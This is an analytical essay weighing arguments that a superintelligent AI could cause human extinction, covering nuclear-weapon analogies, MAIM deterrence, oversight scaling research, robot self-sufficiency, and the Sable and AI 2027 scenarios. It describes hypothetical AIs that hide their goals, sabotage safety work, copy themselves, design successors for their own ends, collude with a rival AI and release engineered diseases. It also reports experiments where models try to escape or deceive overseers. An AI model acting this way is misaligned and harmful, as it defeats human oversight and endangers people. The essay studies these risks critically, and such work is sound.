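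Readers of titotal's review disagreed about whether the failure of one proposed method should make people less worried. One imagined a passenger who warns that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are fine, she says that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. This reader argued that she may be right, but that her listeners should trust the warning a little less. Another reader replied that the real warning was about a saboteur, and that exploding boilers were only one example of what a saboteur might do.

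Ruling out one of the five independent routes lowers the total only from 41% to 34%. The change should be larger if Alice picked the boilers as her clearest example, because her other ideas are then probably weaker. It should be larger still if the reason for the failure applies elsewhere. A quirk of carbon chemistry that ruled out molecular nanotechnology would leave other inventions unaffected. But if nanotechnology failed because experiments always take years and go wrong in ways that theory doesn't predict, most new technology would be harder for an AI to develop in secret.

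### A catch-22, science fiction and the industry's story

Toby Walsh put unknown methods first in his list of five ways AI might kill everyone, which runs from the vaguest and least probable to the most precise and most probable. In his article for the Australian Human Rights Institute, he calls the argument about unknown methods an annoying catch-22. Only a superintelligence could predict what a superintelligence would do, so asking people to imagine it is like asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war. People cannot check whether the threat is real if nobody can describe it.

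Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, the security researcher who blamed negligence for the Hugging Face attack, told the Associated Press that doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking". He said AI companies find these arguments tempting because they help with recruiting. Ball thinks the problem is the framing rather than the numbers. He argues that society has let the AI industry set the terms of debate, and that the industry's leaders promote a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand. On this view, journalists who ask insiders how likely extinction is have already accepted that insiders are the right people to ask.

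Ball has a point about expertise. Someone who trains AI models may know how fast they are improving but has no special knowledge of epidemics, armies or power grids, and most of the disputed premises are about such things. His account of where the story came from is less convincing. He himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book and Hawking's warnings, and Butler and Turing had similar worries before there was an AI industry. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the industry from building superintelligence. A company's motives are a reason to discount its claims, but they don't show that the claims are false.

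Calling a method science fiction is also a weak objection if it only means that the method sounds strange. In the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess the inventions of the next hundred years, which included the nuclear chain reaction. They also argue that sceptics who declare a feat impossible tend to be wrong when physics allows it and any method of achieving it would count. But they concede that sceptics are often right that a technology is further off than enthusiasts think. titotal notes that Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate for molecular nanotechnology was far too early. Timing matters because if an AI needed 60 years to develop a weapon, people would have that long to notice.

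Coxon has admitted on X, as ABC News noted, that he must get better at explaining how extinction would happen and that he finds concrete scenarios very hard to get across. This is partly because any particular scenario is improbable in its details, so a critic can always find a step to doubt. Anyone who did know a method that would work would also have good reason not to publish it. Defenders would therefore struggle to give a convincing scenario even if they were right, and just as much if no such method existed, so their failure to describe one is only weak evidence either way.

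### What could count against the argument

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, thinks it is a mistake to expect a bulletproof argument on either side. He takes the risk seriously but finds the current arguments for and against it weak. He has seen few people change their minds about anything important, and many seem to follow their friends. He contrasts this with physics, where the evidence quickly convinced physicists that moving clocks run slow, and later convinced him as a teenager who had not believed it.

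Waiting to see who wins would settle the matter too late, but researchers could test parts of the argument earlier. In the airport example, the prediction depends on the driver's aims, planning and knowledge of the city. Researchers could test an AI's planning and knowledge with something like handicap chess. They could set AI systems against skilled people in simulated business, cyber defence or war, give the people more money, computers or troops, and measure how large an advantage each new system could overcome. The argument would be stronger if the advantage people needed to stop the AI kept growing, as it has in chess, and weaker if it hardly grew even as the systems became much more capable.

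Forecasting offers another test. If an AI far surpassed people in mathematics but predicted wars, elections and markets no better than good human forecasters, that would suggest that chaos limits what intelligence can achieve. Evidence about a step that many unknown methods share would be especially useful, because it would bear on all of them. For instance, independent teams could repeatedly check whether strong models can obtain computers or laboratory work without anyone noticing. If models kept failing even as they improved, every method that depends on secrecy would become less likely.

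A defender who dismisses every such result by saying that a true superintelligence would be different is no longer making the kind of prediction that Yudkowsky described. That kind of prediction has content because some results would show it to be wrong. A true superintelligence might still be different, since no test can cover a system that doesn't exist yet.

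## The comparison with nuclear weapons

In the early 1940s physicists had to judge the dangers of a nuclear bomb before anyone had built one, and people who worry about superintelligence often compare their situation to this. They use the comparison to support at least four claims: that an idea on paper can lead to enormous physical power within a few years, that scientists can work out the chance of a catastrophe before risking it, that AI is as serious a danger as nuclear war, and that rival countries could deter one another from building a superintelligence. The history supports some of these claims much better than others.

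### From "moonshine" to Hiroshima

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in England that hopes of releasing great energy by splitting atoms were "moonshine", in a speech reported in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933). The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* recounts that the next day Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, thought of a way to do it. Neutrons have no electric charge, so they can enter a nucleus easily. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more, and 80 rounds of doubling would produce about 10²⁴ reactions. Less than 12 years later, an American atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima.

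Yudkowsky and Soares tell this story in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online supplement to their book. They also describe a later exchange in which the physicist Enrico Fermi dismissed the chain reaction as "Nuts!" When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi put its chances at 10%. Rabi answered that 10% was not a remote possibility if people might die of it. Fermi's team ran the first chain reaction in December 1942.

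The story is good evidence that leading experts can be wrong about what is possible, and that the gap between an idea and a weapon can be short. But in 1933 Szilard was mostly wrong too. He patented his idea without knowing which element would work, and one of his suggestions, beryllium, would have used up energy instead of releasing it. He searched for years without success, and in December 1938 he told the British Admiralty, which was keeping the patent secret, that he no longer needed the patent. That same month, chemists in Berlin found what he had been missing, the splitting of uranium. Someone who had ignored Szilard until then would have been reasonable, but would have had less than seven years' warning before the first atomic bomb.

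Other bold predictions about the atom failed. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, but by the end of 1975 no one had built a fusion power station. Anyone who remembers only Rutherford's mistake will overrate ideas that experts dismiss.

Szilard's idea also gave him no power by itself. In 1939 he had to get Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt before the American government took much notice, and the Manhattan Project then drew on the resources of a wartime state. An AI that had invented a weapon would need similar support and resources. Getting them would be somewhat easier because thousands of people can evidently help to build a weapon without knowing it, at least when they trust the organisation that employs them. Young women working for the project at Oak Ridge in Tennessee adjusted dials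 on machines that separated uranium, and most learned what they had been making only after Hiroshima.

### Calculating the danger beforehand

By 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later led the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, had thought of the "terrible possibility" that an atomic explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020) describes how several physicists worked on the problem and concluded that this couldn't happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in a 1946 report.

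They compared two quantities. In air hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, the fusion would release energy, but hot electrons would also radiate energy away. The reaction could spread only if each newly heated region gained more energy than it lost, so the margin of safety was:

safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy released

A factor above 1 means the reaction dies out. Where the physicists were unsure of a quantity, they assumed the worst, for instance that nitrogen nuclei fused every time they collided. Even so, at 11 billion degrees the losses were about a thousand times the gains. At roughly ten times that temperature, the factor fell to about 1.6, which they found disquieting. But Yiu notes that real bombs reach only tens of millions of degrees. The three physicists still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and rested on few experiments. Later calculations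 ruled the possibility out completely.

A well-known version of the story comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who in 1959 reported a conversation with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. By her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, denied this in the 1970s, writing that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

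Bethe was right about the physics, since air either can sustain the reaction or can't. A probability still makes sense as the chance that the physicists had made a mistake:

total risk = (risk if the calculation is right × chance that it is right) + (risk if it is wrong × chance that it is wrong)

Suppose the calculation shows no risk, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious error, and an error would leave a 1% chance of disaster. The total risk is then one in 100,000, which is above Compton's reported limit.

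Los Alamos made a serious error eight years after the ignition report. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, it exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers had expected 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but the bomb yielded 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that they hadn't realised how much their new fuel would add to the explosion. Fallout spread over about 18,000 square kilometres and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The outcry helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

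An error of about a factor of two was disastrous for the people near Bikini, but a similar error in the ignition calculation would not have changed its conclusion, because the safety margin was a factor of a thousand even at temperatures no bomb could reach.

Nobody can calculate such a margin for a superintelligence. Physicists knew the equations that governed hot air, but no equation links how a company trains an AI to what the AI will later do. Assuming the worst doesn't help either. Nitrogen was safe even in the worst case, but the worst case for AI is a system that wants everyone dead and is able to kill them, so a worst-case analysis would predict extinction whatever the actual risk. An AI, unlike air, may also behave differently when it is being tested. The closest equivalent to the nitrogen calculation is to show that a system is too weak to do serious harm, as the International AI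 Safety Report did for the models of early 2026, but that argument stops working as the models improve.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, nevertheless called on AI companies in 2025 to calculate, before building a superintelligence, the probability that they would lose control of it. He named this probability the Compton constant. He and three colleagues had already tried to take a first step in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025). They had language models play games in which one model tried to escape or deceive and another tried to stop it, and estimated how well a chain of overseers would do if each one checked a slightly stronger model than the last. When the strongest model was 400 Elo points above the first overseer, the estimated chance of success ranged from 9.4% in a simulated escape to 51.7% in a debate,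 where a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that these games are much simpler than real oversight and that they told the models to deceive. They also could not study such oversight in real use, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading company using such methods in production. Their constant also measures loss of control, which might leave people alive, whereas burning the atmosphere would have killed everyone.

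Their paper does make a useful point about repeated risks. If a company takes a chance *p* of permanently losing control once every *τ* years, the time until control has a 50% chance of being gone is:

half-life = *τ* × ln(½) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

The half-life is about 6.6 years for a yearly risk of 10% and about 231,000 years for a yearly risk of three in a million. American regulators want the chance of damage to a reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 a year, and engineers can estimate that chance from how often pumps and valves fail. AI companies have no such failure rates. If they published a Compton constant today, it would mostly be an opinion, but they would have to list their assumptions, which outsiders could then dispute.

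Even a reliable estimate of the risk wouldn't settle who may accept it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers can refuse, but in 1945 nobody asked the world's 2.3 billion people whether they accepted the risk that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. A three-in-a-million risk of killing all of them amounts to about 7,000 deaths on average, while a 10% risk of killing everyone alive today amounts to 820 million.

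### Ranking AI with nuclear war

In 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The one-sentence statement came from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) quotes it in full.

The statement calls the risk a global priority, which is a claim about how much attention it deserves. Someone who thinks AI is far less likely than nuclear war to kill anyone could still sign it, because extinction would be so much worse. The statement also compares unlike outcomes, since a nuclear war would probably leave billions of survivors. It gives no reasons, so the signatures show that many well-informed people were worried, but not which premises they accepted. Coxon went much further in September 2026, writing, as Axios reported, "No other human activity poses this level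 of danger."

The evidence for the danger from nuclear weapons is more direct. They have killed people in two cities, governments have tested more than 2,000 of them, and people can count the warheads. The danger from superintelligence is a prediction about something that doesn't exist yet. Brookings argues on related grounds that researchers with limited resources should deal with more urgent harms from AI first. Szilard's story is a reason to doubt this argument, because a nuclear bomb was also only a prediction in 1938, and by 1945 it was too late to stop anyone from learning how to build one.

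An October 2025 statement, signed by Nobel laureates among others, went beyond asking for attention and called for a ban on building superintelligence until experts agree that it can be done safely, according to The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025). The 1963 treaty followed hundreds of tests and visible injuries, so supporters of a ban agreed before any superintelligence existed would have to persuade governments with much less evidence of harm.

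The dangers also overlap. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence by helping a country find its enemy's missiles and submarines, or by guiding fast attacks on the enemy's command systems. A country that expected to lose its weapons in a first strike would have a reason to use them early. This could happen even if the AI couldn't find the submarines, as long as the other side believed it could.

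### Could countries deter one another?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other even after a surprise attack. This arrangement, known as mutual assured destruction, gave both a strong reason not to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a version for AI called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the data company Scale AI.

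They argue that a country with the only superintelligence could dominate all the others, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might start with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Knowing this, no country would try to build a superintelligence alone. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be a large group of AIs designing their own successors without human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that this differs from nuclear deterrence because rivals would act to prevent a country from succeeding, not to punish it afterwards. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from getting a nuclear bomb.

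Critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, pointed out that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. A simple calculation makes the objection clearer. Let *V* be the value of winning, *q* the chance of escaping sabotage, and *D* the damage that sabotage does beyond ending the project. A country that stops gets nothing. One that carries on can expect:

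*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D*

If sabotage only ends the project, *D* is close to zero and carrying on looks better whenever *q* is above zero. With a 10% chance of escaping sabotage, the extra damage would have to exceed a ninth of the value of dominating the world to deter the country. Nuclear deterrence works because *D* is the loss of a country's cities. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a country carries on, because protecting its data centres would cost money and slow it down, and the threat might push it towards less dangerous methods.

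Another dispute is whether sabotage would work. Hendrycks and Khoja say that data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground and that their supply chains are fragile. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by one of the three RAND critics, counters that the threat isn't credible because neither the US nor China could carry it out without using nuclear weapons.

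Rivals would also have to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model built relatively cheaply. A country might bomb a harmless cloud-computing project or notice a real breakthrough too late. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They may be right, but MAIM's last resort is an attack on a nuclear power's territory, which could start the kind of war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

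Deterrence works on governments, which is its main limit for the extinction argument. It might stop a government from allowing a superintelligence to be built, but once one existed and had copied itself to other countries, bombing the original data centre would achieve little.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A bomb has no goals, so it can't lie to its guards, recruit helpers or wait for a better moment. Tegmark told Democracy Now! in July 2026 that AI systems now have goals that they can actively pursue. This makes AI potentially much more dangerous than a weapon, but it also means that developers could give AI good goals and it would refuse to do harm.

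AI's many peaceful uses mostly strengthen the case for worry. Nuclear technology also has peaceful uses, but a power station is a different device from a warhead. With AI, the same model may be able to help a hospital plan its operations and break into the hospital's network, so governments can't ban the dangerous version and keep the useful one. People will also connect AI to important systems because it works well, which they would never do with a bomb. However, AI also gives defenders better tools for finding software flaws or tracking disease.

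A thief who steals an AI model, unlike one who steals a warhead, can copy it as often as the available computers allow. This makes AI harder to contain, although for now the strongest models need expensive hardware that few organisations own.

Nuclear bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large plants to produce and which inspectors can track. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. Only a few companies can make them, which gives governments a way to limit who builds the most powerful systems. But the minimum amount of uranium in a bomb depends on physics and hardly changes, while the computing needed for a given level of AI ability falls as methods improve. Limits on chips will therefore probably become less effective each year.

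Nuclear tests are hard to hide. In 1949 an American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet test within days, and instruments around the world now detect even small underground explosions. A training run produces no such signal, and a company can use a powerful model internally for months before outsiders hear of it. This makes agreements on AI harder to check than the 1963 test ban treaty was. Commercial AI is more open than a secret weapon in one respect, because companies want customers, and so millions of people eventually use most leading models and discover their faults.

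### Eight decades without a nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and optimists sometimes take this as evidence that humanity can live with a very dangerous technology. If the chance of nuclear war were the same every year, *p*, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would be:

(1 − *p*)⁸¹

If the yearly risk were 5%, the chance of this record would be under 2%, so the record is strong evidence against a risk that high. The chance would be 44% at a yearly risk of 1% and 92% at 0.1%. The record is therefore only weak evidence about whether the yearly risk is nearer 1% or 0.1%, a difference that would matter enormously over the next few centuries.

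A record of avoiding extinction would be a misleading guide to the risk, because only survivors could observe it. This matters much less for nuclear war, since most possible nuclear wars would leave survivors to record them.

The near misses are a reason to favour the higher estimates. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979 American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into them. Officers checked other sensors, which showed no attack. Both mistakes were stopped, but this does not prove that safeguards work, because the decision in 1962 would have rested with the captain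 if Arkhipov had been on a different submarine.

Governments also had time to learn. Washington and Moscow did not set up a direct emergency line until 1963, after the Cuban crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. They could learn from the early failures because none came close to killing everyone. AI has so far produced small failures too, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and companies can learn from them in the same way, but only as long as the failures stay small. An AI might also mislead the people checking on it, which the missiles did not do to the officers in 1979.

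## Whether an AI could do without people, and whether people could stop it

An AI that had misled everyone who checked on it would still need people to keep its computers running. AI models run on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and frequent repairs. If everybody died tomorrow, most power stations would run out of fuel or be shut down by their safety systems within days or weeks, and the AI would stop running.

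An AI with further goals would therefore have a reason to wait, but only if it planned ahead and judged its position correctly. One that didn't care about surviving, or that wrongly believed its robots could keep it running without people, might go ahead anyway. An AI that needed a few million technicians might keep them alive and let everyone else die.

### What people do for an AI today

Computing hardware breaks often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. Software almost always restarted the work without help from staff, but it could do so only while there were working machines to run it on.

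Making new chips is much harder than restarting old ones. Much of the ultra-pure quartz that chipmakers rely on comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. To replace people, an AI would need robots that could run the mines, chip plants, power stations and transport, repair all of them, and build more robots.

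Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she stresses that this depends on what people have built as well as on how clever the AI is. A brilliant AI would not be self-sufficient if people still did all the work at power stations and no robots were available to take over. An AI that ran on solar panels for ten years and then broke down would not be self-sufficient either.

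Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to estimate the number carefully and track it, because the danger would grow well before the number reached zero. If an AI needed only a few thousand people, it might be able to coerce that many or find enough volunteers.

### Robots or nanotechnology

Alexei Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, argues that an AI can't kill everyone and then rule the planet unless it has machinery that works without people. Molecular nanotechnology would suit the AI best, because it might be able to build this quickly and secretly, and use it to replace chips as well as workers. But many people doubt that such technology is possible, so Turchin also describes a slower route. The AI first gains control of one country through human figureheads, then builds robots that build more robots.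 It attacks everyone else only once the robots can do the work of an economy about as large as the world's today, and it uses several known kinds of weapon together.

The AI would be most vulnerable while it was building the robots. Turchin thinks this might take about a year and that chip plants would be the hardest part. Other countries could bomb the factories if they realised what the factories were for. The fictional Skynet starts a nuclear war too early, because the war would destroy most of the industry it needs to make robots.

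Some readers of Turchin's argument thought an AI could skip this stage. After a catastrophe, a few surviving robots might build others from salvaged car parts and run on rooftop solar panels, which last 25 to 30 years. Chips would be the main difficulty, although an AI might use simple, slow manufacturing methods that companies reject as too expensive. Another reader objected that a robot made of scrap would be clumsier than the robot that made it, so each generation would be worse. Scavenging may be possible, but an AI with only a handful of robots could lose everything in one accident, so it would have a strong reason to wait.

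Turchin's route also assumes that the AI must hide its robots, but the AI might be able to sell them instead. Companies would buy robots that could maintain a data centre, and few governments would bomb a profitable factory on their own territory.

### How soon robots could replace people

In January 2026 Cotra thought that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed with her in a joint interview. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years, gives a median estimate of 50 years, and sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

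Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because their software isn't good enough, and that software is improving fast. Lee expects the robots' hardware to hold them back for longer. A human body can work for decades and heals after small injuries, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth buying. He also points to delivery robots from the company Starship, which seemed to work well when he saw them six years earlier. He expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still aren't.

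Even good robots might leave a few tasks to people. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire someone for the rest, because that is cheaper than building a machine that can do everything. These tasks would be scattered around the world. If a factory needs metal from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be at that mine when the equipment jams.

Some necessary knowledge isn't written down either. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it's profitable, and that a very capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

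Lee has the better evidence about robots so far, but his forecast relies on AI not finding a radically different technology. Cotra thinks superintelligent systems might develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves before ordinary robots are good enough. Lee accepts that this could happen but thinks it might take decades.

### How fast robots could multiply

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe three stages of rapid growth in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). In the first, AI tells human workers what to do, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the robot factories can copy themselves about once a year. In the third, nanotechnology might cut that time to days or weeks.

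Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure for the second stage, using American government data on what 402 industries buy from one another. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and building extra factories instead would be of little use because there would be nobody to staff them. If factories could make their own workers, the economy could put nearly everything into growth. Binder calculates that output would then double roughly every year, or in under two years if construction time is included. Growth would be slower at first, with electricity generation, for example, taking about four years to double the first time.

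This calculation assumes that AI can already do all the mental work people do and that robots can use that ability in any physical job. Lee's leftover tasks would matter less for growth than for whether AI could do without people. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy needed more workers. But that economy would still collapse if the AI running it killed the people still working in it.

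The time an AI would need to build enough robots follows from a simple formula:

years needed = doubling time × log₂(robots needed ÷ robots at the start)

Suppose the AI needs 50 million robots, in line with Cotra's guess, each doing one person's work. If it starts with about 13,000, the number of humanoid robots shipped in 2025, and the total doubles every year, it will reach 50 million in about 12 years. If the total doubled every six months, it would take six years. If a fifth of the robots broke beyond repair each year, the total would grow by 80% a year instead of doubling, and it would take 14 years.

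If people wanted to build the robots, their factories would speed up production more than any of these changes would. Binder notes that humanoid robots use much the same kinds of parts as cars, and the world makes around 90 million vehicles a year. Factories that made a million robots a month would produce 50 million in just over four years, without any doubling.

### Sable and the race to 2030

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable, as an illustration and not a forecast. Sable hides its aims from the company that made it, runs copies of itself elsewhere, and gains money and human helpers. It still needs people, but another company might soon build a rival, so it causes an epidemic that kills many people but not everyone. Governments devote their AI chips to finding treatments, which makes them dependent on Sable, and they welcome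 robots to replace the workers who have died. Once the robots can build and maintain everything Sable needs, it makes itself far more intelligent, and its growing industry eventually leaves people nowhere to live.

This story depends most on the assumption that Sable can judge the damage correctly on its first attempt. An epidemic that was too mild wouldn't make people hand over control, and one that was too severe would leave the power stations without workers before the robots were ready.

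*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a best guess at what might happen, told mostly month by month. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in a podcast interview (AXRP's *50*, 2026) that "best guess" applies to the main points and that each specific detail is unlikely. The scenario has one ending in which people slow down and stay in control, and another, the "race" ending, in which everyone dies.

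In the race ending, researchers at an invented American company find signs in September 2027 that its best AI is sabotaging their safety work. A Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using the AI. The AI designs a successor to serve its own aims, and the successor becomes a trusted adviser to the government. The American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own side to build weapons and robots faster. Human workers move into new industrial zones, where an AI directs them through phones and smart glasses, and by the end of 2028 the factories are making a million robots a month. In 2029 the two AIs agree to merge into a single successor. It waits until it can't lose, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases and sends drones after the survivors.

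This version depends most on the race. If the American company had been two years ahead, the committee could have stopped using the AI without giving up much. The robot numbers are roughly consistent with the dates. If production reached a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and then doubled each year, factories would have made about 30 million more by mid-2030, which fits Cotra's guess of tens of millions of workers.

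Both AIs get people to build their own replacements. The race ending is more believable on this point because it requires only that governments and investors want profitable machines and fear their rivals, whereas Sable has to cause a disaster of exactly the right size.

### How the dates have moved

The year in the title *AI 2027* was the single most likely one its authors gave for AI to match people across the board. Many people have taken it as the year they expected the world to end, but even in their scenario people die three years later. Their median estimates for that kind of AI were later than 2027, because they thought it might take much longer than they expected but couldn't come much sooner. When newspapers reported in January 2026 that they had pushed back their dates for the destruction of humanity, they replied in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts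 have changed since AI 2027* that the articles contained substantial errors.

Their estimates have since moved earlier. The first milestone in the table comes when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. The second, harder milestone comes when it would rather rely only on AIs for research than only on the best human researchers.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
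|---|---|---|---|
| around the end of 2025 | AI programmers | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AI programmers | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | AI researchers | probably 2027 | probably 2027 |

The first two rows give medians from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the project's AI 2027 scenario. The project raised this estimate to 70–90% in August. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, largely because AI was helping. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from this that AI's contribution to AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all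 mental work by the end of 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed AI progress.

Others think they moved too far. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's evidence is about automating AI research and can't show that the resulting systems will quickly surpass experts in every other field. Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo in November, gives AI about a 20% chance of surpassing every human expert before 2029. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

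Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, points out that people use "timelines" for several events, including the arrival of a capable AI, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, a visible takeover and everyone's death. These could be years apart. By his account, Paul Christiano thinks AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months. If they did, they would almost certainly still need human labour, so they would have to keep at least some people alive and working.

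### Switching off data centres

In AI 2027, the AI considers an open coup in late 2027 but decides against it because people could probably still "pull the plug". A large AI data centre can use as much electricity as a city, so the power company knows where it is. If the power is cut, backup generators usually have enough fuel for a day or two. As long as an AI runs only in a few such buildings, people can stop it within days.

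People would fail to switch an AI off if they could no longer manage without it. In the scenario, officials and the company agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres, but the AI is so useful that the committee keeps it running. Within a few months, senior officials who use it every day feel that losing it would be like losing a best friend. A government that wanted to remain able to shut the AI down would have to practise working without AI before it became too dependent.

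The law doesn't always require AI developers to have an off switch. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down every copy they controlled, but the governor vetoed it. Such a rule wouldn't cover copies on other people's computers.

Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's extinction study, examined more drastic measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He considered destroying electronics with nuclear explosions high above the Earth, shutting down the whole internet, and using other AI programs to hunt down the hostile one. He found that all three had serious drawbacks and might not work. The first two would cut off hospitals, banks and food suppliers. An ordinary power switch would do far less harm, but it would work only before the AI had spread.

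### Warnings and slow agreements

Smaller incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, could persuade people to act in time. Cotra suggests watching especially for AI systems that take steps towards self-sufficiency, because any AI seriously attempting a takeover would have to take those steps.

False alarms could make people ignore a real warning. If one alarm in a hundred were genuine, a company would have to shut down its best system a hundred times to catch one dangerous AI, and its managers would probably lose patience long before that. In the race ending, people remember earlier predictions of disaster that didn't come true, so they laugh at the new ones. Warnings may also become rarer as AI improves, because a more capable system makes fewer clumsy mistakes. A year without warnings could mean that developers had fixed the problem or that the AI had become better at hiding it.

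Even if everyone believed a warning, governments would still have to reach an agreement. The Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, was a quick success by the standards of treaties, yet governments signed it 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole. In the race ending, people have about three months between the first clear signs of sabotage and their last plausible chance of keeping control. China offers major concessions in return for a pause, but the American president refuses because his country is winning.

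The *AI 2027* team now wants governments to agree beforehand. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would do this by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. Binder doubts that the world could hold back automated industry for long, because any country that allowed it would become vastly richer within a few years.

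### Protection against disease

Engineered diseases cause most of the deaths in the race ending, even though the AI has already given people cures for most illnesses. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (Vitalik, 2025) that this outcome is far from certain if both sides have powerful AI. Medicine that advanced would presumably also help people detect and block new diseases.

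Some defences don't need advanced AI. Laboratories can test sewage for unfamiliar genetic material, which may reveal an infection before anyone feels ill. If they noticed a disease when one person in 1,000 had it, and infections doubled every four days, it would reach everyone after about ten more doublings, or 40 days. In practice it would take longer, because the spread slows as fewer people remain to infect.

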